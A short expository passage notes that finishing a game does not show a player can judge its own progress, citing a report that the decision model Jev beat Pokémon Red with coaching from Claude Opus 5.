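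Finishing a game does not by itself show that the player can judge its own progress. In September 2026, a developer announced that Jev, a decision model that isn't a language model, had beaten *Pokémon Red* in under a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev picked its moves from a list of choices and that Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.
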